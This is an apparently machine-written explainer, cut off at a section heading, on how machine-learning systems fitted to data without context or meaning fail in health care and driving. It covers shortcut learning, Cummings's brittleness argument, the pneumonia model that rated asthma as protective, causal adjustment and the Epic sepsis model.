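# Machine learning without context or meaning, and the risks in health care and transport

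## What it means for a learning system to lack context or meaning

In machine learning, engineers build a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Hospitals use such programs to read scans and estimate which patients are likely to get worse. Car makers and robotaxi companies use them to find pedestrians, predict traffic and steer. Many researchers object that these programs pick up statistical patterns without understanding the situation behind the data or what the data stand for, and that this makes them dangerous wherever a mistake can kill someone.

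In this objection, context means facts about the situation that change what an input means or how to respond to it, such as why a doctor treated a patient or where a pedestrian is crossing. Semantics means what a feature, label, sign or word stands for in the world, as opposed to its statistical relations to other data. Whether a program can work without context or semantics depends a good deal on how it learns.

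### Fitting a model to examples

Most of the systems in question rely at least partly on supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each of which pairs an input *x* (a photograph, a row from a patient's record) with the right answer *y*, known as the label. They choose a family of functions *f* with adjustable numbers θ, the parameters; a large neural network has millions or billions of them. A loss function *L* measures how wrong a single prediction is. Training is then a search for the parameters that make the average loss over the *n* examples as small as possible:

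$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Developers often add a term that discourages needlessly complicated functions, but that term has nothing to do with causes either. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, adds that training rarely reaches zero loss. Even zero loss on the training examples would guarantee nothing about new ones, because the known statistical guarantees rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

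A city that wants to warn drivers of slippery roads might train a model on pictures from street cameras. Let *c* stand for a wet sheen on the asphalt and *s* for open umbrellas on the pavement. Rain produces both, and in the training pictures they always appear together, so *c* = *s* in every example. A model can therefore use the sheen, the umbrellas or a blend of the two and make the same predictions, with the same average loss. If the model computes a score *w₁c* + *w₂s*, training can determine the sum *w₁* + *w₂* but not how it is divided between the two weights, and nothing in the formula represents the fact that tires slide because of the wet asphalt and not the umbrellas.

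An exact tie is less serious than a case where the umbrellas fit the training data better than the sheen does. Umbrellas are easier to spot, so suppose they give the right answer in 97 percent of the training pictures and the sheen in 95 percent. Minimizing the average error therefore selects the umbrella model, whose error is 0.03 rather than 0.05. If the road then ices over at four in the morning, when nobody is outside, the model classes it as safe.

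The umbrellas are a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere, and that the designers did not mean the model to use. Rain is a confounder, a factor that influences both the predictor and the outcome and so links them without one causing the other. The icy night is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Testing the model on held-back pictures from the same cameras would not expose the fault, because umbrellas and wet roads coincide in those pictures too. External validation, which means testing on data from a place or time that played no part in building the model, is more likely to expose it, but the umbrella model would still score well in a second rainy city.

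Even small changes in real conditions can make a learning system perform worse. The National Academies describe a drone-racing system, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a slight change to the racetrack, human champions outflew it easily. In medicine, models trained on particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on scans from other machines.

Engineers often respond by limiting the system to an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, patients) in which it is meant to work, such as dry freeways in daylight. This works to the extent that someone can list the conditions that matter and recognize when they no longer hold. The National Academies are pessimistic about both. Many developers train on data gathered for another purpose, so the limits of what the data cover are vague, and it is difficult to determine with existing methods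 whether a new input falls within them.

### Three things that may be missing

People who complain that a model lacks context or meaning can have quite different gaps in mind.

A learning system can lack context about how its data came about. School records may show that pupils with private tutors get lower marks than pupils without. A parent could explain that families hire tutors for children who are struggling, but a model fitted to the marks contains only the association, not the explanation. A school that used the model to decide who should have a tutor would take help away from the children who need it.

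Another kind of context is the situation at the moment of use. A raised palm is an order to stop when it comes from someone in uniform at a junction where the traffic lights have failed, but a greeting when it comes from a person on the far pavement. The hand looks the same in both pictures, so what a driver should do depends on the rest of the scene, and perhaps on what happened a minute earlier.

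The remaining gap is between labels or words and what they refer to. In a column headed "temp", the entry 38 could be a person's fever in Celsius, the temperature outdoors on a chilly morning in Fahrenheit, or the number of temporary workers in a staffing table. A learning algorithm will process the 38 the same way in all of these tables unless something else in the data distinguishes them.

### Cummings's argument from brittleness

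Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has argued for years against learning systems in transport and medicine. Her argument in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) is roughly as follows.

1. Learned perception is brittle, meaning that it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. A vision system needs tens of thousands of pictures to learn one kind of object, and what it learns is that certain mathematical relationships belong together under a label. Snow on a lane marking, or a branch across a sign, can break the match.
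2. People perceive in two directions. Bottom-up reasoning builds only from sensory information. Top-down reasoning uses knowledge and expectations to interpret sensory information that is incomplete, as when a driver infers where a snow-covered line must run.
3. Machine learning supplies only the bottom-up half. It detects patterns but has no sense of causality, which people rely on in novel situations.
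4. Complex tasks involve four levels of behavior, with uncertainty rising from each to the next. Skill is keeping a car between the lines. Rule-following is stopping at a stop sign. Knowledge is recognizing a stop sign half hidden by leaves. Expertise is coping with several signs that contradict one another, where no clear rule applies and the driver has to judge.
5. Learning systems do well at skill when their sensors are reliable. Knowledge and expertise require top-down reasoning, and safety-critical work sometimes requires both.

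The first three levels come from the engineer Jens Rasmussen's 1983 taxonomy, and she added expertise. She concludes that such systems should not operate in safety-critical settings without "significant human oversight." She thinks more data will not fix them, because each new sensor or set of conditions requires collecting data and retraining again. She also doubts that combining neural networks with hand-written rules would help.

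Cummings's main illustration is a collision in Las Vegas in November 2017. In her telling, the driver of a tractor-trailer was backing up very slowly to gain room to maneuver, and he expected the vehicle behind him to back up too, as almost any human driver would. That vehicle was a driverless shuttle, which stayed where it was, and the truck hit it. The example shows a machine with no access to ordinary negotiation between drivers. It is weaker evidence about learning, because by her own account the shuttle could not operate in reverse and had no rule for the situation, so it could not have backed away even if it had read the truck driver's intentions perfectly. Later crashes of the same type support her point better. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, her position paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, cites several federal crash reports in which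 self-driving cars did not edge backwards for a turning truck.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the least secure. Researchers routinely train networks to fill in a missing part of an image from the rest of it, which comes close to her own definition of perception driven by expectation. Two crashes she discusses also weaken the premise. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, which she wrote for IEEE Spectrum in 2023 after a period as senior safety adviser at the US road-safety regulator, describes how a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, a model had estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected laser measurements that located it correctly. In the other crash, a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn,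 although that car was going too fast to do so. In both cases the software had an expectation, but it was wrong and nothing in the system overruled it. A better version of premise 3 might be that learned expectations reflect what was frequent in the training data, and that the system has no independent knowledge of buses or physics to correct them.

Cummings has shifted the emphasis of her argument since 2021. The IEEE Spectrum article describes both language models and driving software as statistical guessers that cannot understand a situation, though she also rejects calls to ban autonomous vehicles. The 2025 paper extends the four levels to generative AI and software agents. In it, she grants that existing methods have made drones highly reliable at skill and rule-following, but argues that knowledge and expertise remain beyond them. Much of her evidence on language models comes from tests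 of GPT-4, which, for example, produced a workable plan without substantial human help in about 12 percent of attempts. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to later models.

By September 2026, she was stressing unpredictability. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she said that neural networks are non-deterministic by design and that people in medicine, transport and defense do not appreciate how much this raises the chance of a wrong answer. But not all neural networks are non-deterministic. A trained image classifier normally returns the same output for the same picture, and language models vary mostly because developers have them draw each next word at random from a list of likely ones. Her other examples of unpredictability are more convincing, such as a car that behaves differently on the same stretch of road at different hours, possibly because of the angle of the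 sun.

She has also documented problems with her own remedy. In her driving-simulator study, people's brain activity dropped on average after about 20 minutes, even when they were in charge of the car. She told Physics Today that every self-driving car today has remote operators "babysitting" it, and that Waymo's robotaxis brought San Francisco to gridlock during a power cut in December 2025 because they were waiting for responses from their remote operators. The National Academies likewise report that human monitoring breaks down as tasks grow more complex and each person supervises more robots. So human oversight can fail too, and a company needs evidence that it works as much as it needs evidence that the software does.

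### Tables without meanings and roads without end

Data scientists make a milder form of the complaint, worrying more about lost accuracy and wasted effort than about deaths. In *A Vision for Semantically Enriched Data Science*, Khurana, Srinivas and colleagues (2023) observe that efforts to automate machine learning have left the semantics of the data "relatively untouched." Their example is a table for predicting diabetes, with columns for age, height and weight. An experienced analyst recognizes "Ht" as a person's height, recalls that doctors combine height and weight into the body mass index, and adds that index as a new column. For a loan application with two applicants, the analyst would add their incomes and divide the total by the amount they want to borrow. Automated tools mostly try arithmetic combinations of columns without any information about what the columns represent.

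Khurana and colleagues propose supplying the meanings of columns by matching them to encyclopedias, other tables and formulas in published code. They acknowledge that this is hard. By one estimate, only 3 percent of the tables in a crawl of 3.5 billion web pages can be matched to DBpedia, a large database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Their criticism does not rule out a model working without these meanings. For example, body mass index is weight divided by height squared, and a flexible model with data from enough patients could approximate that relationship from the raw columns. Knowing that "Ht" means height reduces the data a model needs and makes the result easier to check, but it is not essential.

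The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes the difficulty to rare events. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, he asks whether the field should stop forcing current methods to fit and look for new ways to handle an "endless array of edge cases," unusual situations that few or no training examples resemble. He expects automated doctors and home robots to have the same problem.

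A hypothetical example shows why rarity is a problem. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each occurred once in 100 million miles, a car would often meet one, about every 10,000 miles. But a training set of 10 million miles would contain an average of 0.1 examples of each kind, so about 90 percent of the kinds would be missing from it. A billion miles would include nearly all of them. How serious the problem is therefore depends on whether the list of odd situations is long or, as Marcus claims, endless, and on whether a model can handle a new kind by using what it learned from others.

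### The case that the gap is one of degree

The opposing view uses the same formula but concludes that error minimization pushes a large model towards context and meaning, and that failures are a sign that the data were too narrow. The slippery-road model could rely on umbrellas only because its training pictures hardly ever showed umbrellas without wet asphalt, or the reverse. The training set could be extended with pictures from a beach resort, where people open umbrellas against the sun, and from empty streets at night. If umbrellas then give the wrong answer in a share *p* of the training pictures, any model that relies on them alone has an error rate of at least *p*, and a model that uses the road surface can do better. On this view, with enough variety every such coincidence fails in some pictures, and the function with the lowest average error is one that tracks what makes roads slippery.

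The error rate of vision systems on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, fell from 26 percent to less than 3 percent as deep networks replaced hand-designed methods. The National Academies say that the scale of modern models and data has produced contextual patterns that earlier methods could not reach, and that some researchers think the result approximates a form of reasoning. In driving, the University of Leicester describes Alpamayo, a project of the chip maker Nvidia, as an attempt to train systems to reason through uncertainty instead of adding more hand-written rules for rare cases. Its models are too demanding to run in a car for now, and developers would have to distill them into smaller ones.

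This argument is more convincing for some kinds of missing knowledge than for others. More varied data should help a great deal with the raised palm, provided the camera also captures the uniform and the dead traffic lights. Neighboring columns will often make clear what the "temp" column means. The tutoring example is harder, because a million more rows of school records would only make the misleading association more precise. The school needs a note of why each family hired a tutor, or an experiment that assigns tutors at random, and more of the same data would provide neither. A language model trained on much of the internet may well have learned that parents hire tutors for struggling children, but one would have to test whether it would apply that fact to a table of marks.

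### A strong claim and a weak one

Critics often treat two different claims as one. The strong claim is that a system trained by minimizing error cannot acquire context or meaning, whatever data it gets. The weak claim is that such training does not guarantee that a system will acquire them in practice, and that nobody can yet check for them well enough before the system is used.

*Why machines do not understand* (2023), a reply to the language researcher Anders Søgaard, makes the strong claim. It says that classification by means of a loss function has "nothing at all to do with semantics" and that what Søgaard counts as meaning inside a language model is only syntax. Khurana and colleagues hold the weak claim, since they want to add the semantics. Cummings moves between the two. Her 2021 article says machine learning "fundamentally" lacks top-down reasoning, but qualifies this with "in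 current formulations" and "at least for the foreseeable future." She is blunter on the podcast The Deep View, where she says companies are never going to solve their cars' difficulty in forming a correct representation of the world. Her call for human oversight requires only the weak claim.

A crash or a missed diagnosis cannot establish the strong claim, because a defender of the system can always reply that the next version will have the missing data. Evidence that a system handled new situations by using the right facts would count heavily against the claim. A single failure in a system that had passed its developers' tests directly supports the weak claim, and it would take a long record of safe use and a reliable method of checking to answer it. A failure that investigators trace to a hand-written rule or a person's decision supports neither claim, since both are about learning.

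### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

An application is safety-critical if its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. The National Academies' examples include flight controls, radiation therapy machines, diagnostic imaging and collision avoidance in cars. Safety engineers define risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below a level society tolerates. That level can be very low. At the 2022 rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

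Average accuracy doesn't measure how serious a model's errors are. A model that makes ten mistakes in 1,000 scans is 99 percent accurate whether it called back ten healthy people for a second look or missed ten tumors. Developers often weight some errors more heavily in the loss function, but the result is still an average over the cases in the data. If one scan in 1,000 shows a deadly condition, a model can miss every case and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

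An error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet counts as excellent, according to the National Academies, while safety standards expect critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close that gap. The comparison is rough, since one misread image need not cause an accident and a car's cameras capture the same pedestrian many times. But repeated images help only if the errors are independent. A network that misreads a scene because nothing like it was in the training data will probably misread the next frame too.

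A company also cannot easily establish such low rates by driving. If a fleet covers *N* miles without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* per mile, at the usual 95 percent confidence. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a study that puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, far more than test fleets could cover before release.

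Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner. The Stanford Daily's *Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Mawakana claimed a 13-times reduction in crashes causing serious injury compared with human drivers. This is the company's own figure, and it describes cars that can call on remote staff. If it is roughly right, it is substantial evidence against the view that software without full human understanding must be more dangerous than a human driver. But the figure is an average, so a fleet could match it and still do the wrong thing every time in a situation that its cars meet once in several million miles.

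## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Doctors must decide whether to admit a patient with pneumonia or send them home with antibiotics. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh built models to help with this decision, and one model included a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The rule accurately described the hospital records, but following it could have killed people, because doctors regard asthma as a serious added danger for patients with pneumonia.

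### A project to treat more patients at home

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center aimed to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat as outpatients. Hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home, according to Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. Hospitals are risky for people with weak immune systems, so low-risk patients could also benefit from being treated at home.

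The project's main dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11 percent of them died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models used 46 facts about each patient, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The eight kinds included a neural network, a program that learns if-then rules, and logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each fact a weight and adds up the weighted values.

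The size of the neural networks' lead depends on the data and the measure. A common measure is AUC, which here is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the networks reached 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but led by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The larger gap probably comes from a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some treated at home, on which a neural network also predicted best. The 1997 comparison instead counted deaths among the patients each model predicted would survive, and all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

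### The asthma rule

Rich Caruana, who had trained neural networks for the project, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the rule program produced the asthma rule one night and the team asked the doctors about it at their next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tended to admit those with pneumonia immediately, often straight to intensive care. This fast, aggressive care had apparently brought their death rate below that of other patients.

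This explanation is plausible, but it is the doctors' judgment, and Caruana gives no figures in either account for how many asthmatics went to intensive care. Doctors may instead have admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia whom they would otherwise have sent home. The dataset contained only admitted patients, so this would lower the asthmatics' death rate even if intensive care did nothing for them. In either case, the low death rate is no evidence that asthmatics would be safe at home.

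Researchers usually call this problem confounding by treatment. Asthma leads to treatment, which then changes the outcome, whereas in the umbrella example, rain caused both the umbrellas and the slippery road. A model with a column for asthma but none for treatment combines the harm from the disease and the benefit from the care into a single number.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew of ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody could inspect the network to find out. The researchers had only inferred that the network learned the asthma pattern, because it was trained on the same data as the rules. They chose logistic regression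 instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

No patient came to harm, but rejecting the network meant giving up 0.09 of AUC. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small improvements in prediction are likely to bring significant gains in care for a disease as common as pneumonia. If so, rejecting the network means misjudging patients whom it would have judged correctly. That decision makes sense if hidden errors like the asthma rule are common or severe enough to outweigh these misjudgments, but nobody could measure that at the time.

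### Observed risk and risk without treatment

Suppose that 90 percent of asthmatics with pneumonia get intensive care and 5 percent of those die, while 20 percent of the untreated asthmatics die. Among all other patients, 11 percent die. The death rate for asthmatics as a whole is then

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.065$$

A model trained on these invented records minimizes its error by predicting 6.5 percent for an asthmatic and 11 percent for anyone else. Both predictions are correct as long as doctors keep treating patients the way they do now. But the hospital wants to know what would happen if it sent asthmatics home. If being at home is like going without intensive care, and the asthmatics who went without it are typical of the rest, 20 percent of those sent home would die. Among 1,000 asthmatics, that would be 200 deaths instead of the 65 the model predicts.

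Statisticians use different notation for the two risks. The observed risk is an ordinary conditional probability, the share of asthmatics in the records who died. For the risk under a chosen treatment they write *do*, a notation associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.065$$

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\ do(\text{no intensive care})) = 0.20$$

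The *do* means that someone sets the treatment for every patient, regardless of what the doctors would have chosen. Ordinary training estimates only the observed risk. As in the tutoring example, more records of the same kind would not change this, and validation at another hospital that treats patients the same way would only confirm the 6.5 percent.

Penalizing dangerous mistakes more heavily does not help either. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tried this with the project's rule program. When all errors counted equally, the rules were 90 percent accurate but rated 99 percent of the test patients as low risk, and almost 10 percent of those patients died. When a death in the low-risk group counted 30 times as much as a false alarm, accuracy fell to 45 percent. The low-risk group shrank to 35 percent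 of patients, of whom only 1 percent died, about what the clinicians wanted.

That was a sensible way to treat some errors as more serious than others, but all the deaths in the calculation happened in hospital. If an asthmatic survived because of intensive care, a low-risk rating would count as correct, whatever the penalty. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that, because the data included no outpatients, using any model learned from it meant assuming that patients rated low risk would not die more often at home than in hospital.

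Caruana points out that the unrepaired model would suit an insurance company, which needs to forecast deaths under the care patients actually receive. The model is wrong only for deciding who gets that care. The missing context therefore includes how people will use the prediction, which a table of past patients doesn't show.

### An additive model that experts can edit

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that people can read term by term. It is a generalized additive model with pairwise terms:

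$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted probability of death *p*, and *g* converts it into log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which serve as the patient's score. The constant *β₀* sets the baseline. Each *f_j* is a curve for a single fact, such as age, and its height at the patient's age is the amount that age adds to or subtracts from the score. Each *f_ij* does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer, and researchers can display it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10 percent risk, and each additional point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

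The training program first fits the single curves, then ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain. The final model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 facts, which gave it 56 terms. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. Most of the small gain over logistic regression may come from the curves' flexibility, because AUC dropped by about 0.01 when the researchers gave the additive model the same coarse bands for age and laboratory values that logistic regression had used. The main result is that the researchers could read the model without losing accuracy.

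The asthma term was again negative. An expert can remove it, which sets it to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. In the invented example, the learned term would be about −0.58 relative to other patients, which lowers an 11 percent risk to 6.5 percent. Removing it would give asthmatics the same 11 percent risk as everyone else, well short of the 20 percent who would die without treatment. To reach 20 percent, the expert would have to redraw the term at about +0.70.

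In 2015, Caruana and colleagues listed deleting the asthma column before training as a possible repair for neural networks, but by 2017 Caruana was saying that removing such variables cannot solve the problem. A possible reason is that the pneumonia data also include columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a count of how many of ten listed diseases, including asthma, each patient has. A model without the asthma column could use these to lower the scores of asthmatics anyway, and the expert would have no asthma term to correct.

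Even with the column in place, the effect may be spread over several terms. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) explains that an effect can be divided between single terms and pairs in many ways without changing any prediction, much as the slippery-road model could split its weights between sheen and umbrellas. His training method is designed to put as much of the effect as possible into the single terms. An editor who deletes the asthma term should still check every pair that contains asthma.

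### Similar reversals in intensive-care records

Ten years later, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) again reported, in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, that a history of asthma lowers the odds of dying from pneumonia, this time by 20 percent. Chronic lung disease lowers them by 18 percent and a history of chest pain by more than 30 percent. The records are the same ones from 1987 and 1988, so this is not new evidence about asthma. But the researchers found that the effects did not depend on the type of model, which supports Caruana's view that the problem is in the data and not the algorithm.

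The newer evidence comes from three datasets on intensive care at one hospital, which reportedly span three decades. The largest covers 76,540 hospital stays. One measurement is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so one would expect the risk of death to keep rising with it. In the most recent dataset, the risk is highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 milligrams per deciliter and then falls sharply. Doctors' use of continuous dialysis jumps at 3 and again at 6. The risk probably falls because dialysis protects the patients with the worst readings, while many with moderate readings do not receive it.

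The creatinine reversal grew stronger between the second dataset and the third. A reversal for blood sodium persisted through all three, with patients above 155 milliequivalents per liter dying less often than patients at 145, the upper end of the healthy range. Other oddities faded, as the risk from blood urea became much smaller and sudden jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, which the authors attribute to better practice.

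These findings are better supported than the explanation for asthma, because the latest records include the treatments, and treatment becomes more common at roughly the levels where risk falls. They are still associations from a single hospital, and Lengerich and colleagues say establishing the cause would require prospective studies. If treatment does explain the lower risk, a model trained on these records could rate patients with severe kidney failure as lower risk than patients with milder disease, and so steer care away from the sicker patients. The researchers also warn that software might treat high creatinine as a goal and recommend withholding treatment to keep it high.

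### What an editor can miss

Reading a model's terms can expose problems that accuracy figures do not show. In the pneumonia data, 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, because the database used 0 both for a normal value and for one that nobody had mentioned. The researchers noticed this because the heart-rate curve had a strange shape. Like the "temp" column, this is a failure of semantics, and recognizing it required a person who knew what a heart rate is.

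But people do not notice everything. Caruana's team found the terms for chest pain and chronic lung disease about 20 years after the original project, in data that several experts had already studied. The rule program had not produced rules about either one. Rules were also hard to review, since the rule-based models in the 1997 comparison by Cooper and colleagues contained between 90 and 427 rules each.

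Lengerich and colleagues have automated part of the search. One of their tests checks whether a sudden jump in a curve fits the outcomes better than a straight line across the same stretch. Another looks for places where a curve stops rising and starts to fall. Both could flag creatinine or sodium. Asthma has only two values, yes and no, so it has no curve to inspect, and someone has to know that the model gives it the wrong sign.

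Some terms are odd without being clearly wrong. In the 2015 model, the risk of dying jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86, then drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, that doctors might treat people over 85 differently, and that the drop is probably due to chance because so few patients were that old. Someone who edits the model to remove every surprising feature will sometimes remove a real effect.

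Large models are also harder to check. The same paper describes a second model, which predicts whether patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. It uses 3,956 facts about each patient and has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues discussed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. That may be enough to explain a particular prediction to a doctor, but it would leave nearly all of the model unchecked for errors like the asthma rule.

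Choosing the replacement value is harder still. The invented example specifies that 20 percent of untreated asthmatics die, so the correct term can be calculated, but real doctors would have to rely on judgment. If one chose +0.3 and another +1.2, the predicted risk for the same asthmatic would be 14 percent or 29 percent. The hospital could not use the test data to decide between them, because those patients received the usual care too. Any change from −0.58 towards the value that reflects the true untreated risk would make the model less accurate on the test set, so the hospital would have to accept a worse score to get a safer model.

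### Estimating the risk without treatment

Instead of asking an expert for the number, researchers can try to estimate the untreated risk directly. This requires records of who received the treatment and of everything that influenced the choice. Let *z* stand for how ill a patient was on arrival. The standard adjustment is to find the death rate among untreated asthmatics at each level of illness, then average those rates using the proportions of all asthmatics at each level:

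$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\ do(\text{no intensive care})) = \sum_z P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\ \text{no intensive care},\ z)\, P(z \mid \text{asthma})$$

So far the example has assumed that the asthmatics who didn't receive intensive care were typical of all asthmatics. Suppose instead that, of 1,000 asthmatics, 500 arrive mildly ill and 500 severely ill, and that doctors keep 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones out of intensive care. If 12 of the 80 and 8 of the 20 die, the death rate among these 100 patients is still 20 percent. But the rate is 15 percent for mild cases and 40 percent for severe ones, so the death rate for all asthmatics without intensive care would be 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 27.5 percent. The simple comparison understated the risk because doctors had mostly withheld intensive care from people who needed it less.

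The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The records must contain every fact that affected both the doctors' choice and the patient's chances. If doctors also went by how frightened or exhausted someone looked, and nobody wrote that down, the estimate will be wrong and the data will give no sign of it.
- Patients of every kind must sometimes go untreated. The estimate for severe cases depends on 20 people, and with 8 deaths among them the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent.
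- The treatment in the records must match the one in the decision. An asthmatic on an ordinary ward has nurses nearby, and an asthmatic at home does not.

The data on 14,199 patients completely fail the second requirement for the decision that mattered, whether to admit a patient, because none of those patients were treated at home. The smaller dataset that Cooper and colleagues used in 2005 did include outpatients. They also counted as bad outcomes not only deaths but severe complications and admissions to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. Under this definition, a patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care no longer counts as a correct low-risk prediction. An asthmatic whom doctors admitted purely as a precaution still might, so the broader definition only reduces the problem.

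With a randomized trial, researchers would not need to record every reason behind the doctors' choices. But Caruana considers it unethical to collect the right data for asthma, since that would mean withholding care from people whom doctors believe to be in danger. Where a trial is impossible, an adjusted estimate is usually better than an editor's guess, because its assumptions are explicit and other researchers can challenge them. The estimate still requires expert judgment, since doctors have to say which facts belong in *z*.

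### Accurate predictions that do harm

If a hospital had used the model to send asthmatics home, it would eventually have noticed the mistake, because patients with low risk scores would have started dying. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, shows mathematically that using a model can harm a group of patients without any such warning, because the model continues to predict well.

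In a hypothetical hospital, two equally large groups of patients all receive intensive care. In group A 10 percent die, and in group B 40 percent. A model that gives B the higher score has an AUC of 0.70. Doctors see the scores, conclude that intensive care is mostly wasted on group B, and stop offering it. Now 70 percent of group B die. The model's AUC rises to 0.81, because deaths are more concentrated in the group it rated as high risk. If the hospital monitored only AUC, it would conclude that the model had improved, even though 30 more of every 100 patients in group B were dying.

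Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted risks with actual death rates, would catch the problem at first, since the model predicted 40 percent for group B and 70 percent died. But hospitals often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on recent patients. The new model would correctly predict 70 percent, which would seem to justify continuing to withhold care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also argue that a model with good calibration both before and after it comes into use has been useless for decisions, because this implies that it did not change outcomes.

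To find out whether a model helps, a hospital therefore has to compare patients' outcomes when doctors use it with outcomes when they don't. Cooper and colleagues recommended in 1997 that anyone planning to send pneumonia patients home based on a model's predictions should first test those predictions, preferably in randomized trials.

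## The sepsis alarm and the timing of its predictions

The pneumonia data did not record treatment, so the benefit of intensive care looked like a benefit of asthma. The Epic Sepsis Model, an early-warning program that hundreds of American hospitals adopted, did include treatments among its inputs. But doctors order tests and drugs because they suspect sepsis, so a model that uses those orders can look accurate while only flagging patients whose doctors already suspect it.

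### An alarm built into the health record

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4 percent increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed. But the early symptoms are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that it can be very hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

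Epic Systems sells health-record software to more than half of American hospitals. Its first sepsis model was a logistic regression, the type of model the Pittsburgh team had preferred for pneumonia. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The inputs included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The software scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggered an alert. At one hospital Aquino describes in the trade magazine CAP Today, clinicians can respond to the alert by indicating that appropriate treatment is already in place.

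According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic counted 170 customers for its sepsis model, representing hundreds of hospitals, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in internal documents.

That figure depended on how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who helped to evaluate the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified past cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Training on such labels favors any input that signals a clinician is about to act, and it treats patients whose sepsis was missed as healthy. People chose these labels, and a different learning method would not have corrected that choice. Singh criticized Epic for using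 a definition that means little to hospitals or patients, but he did not accuse it of a mistake in its analysis.

### The external validation of 2021

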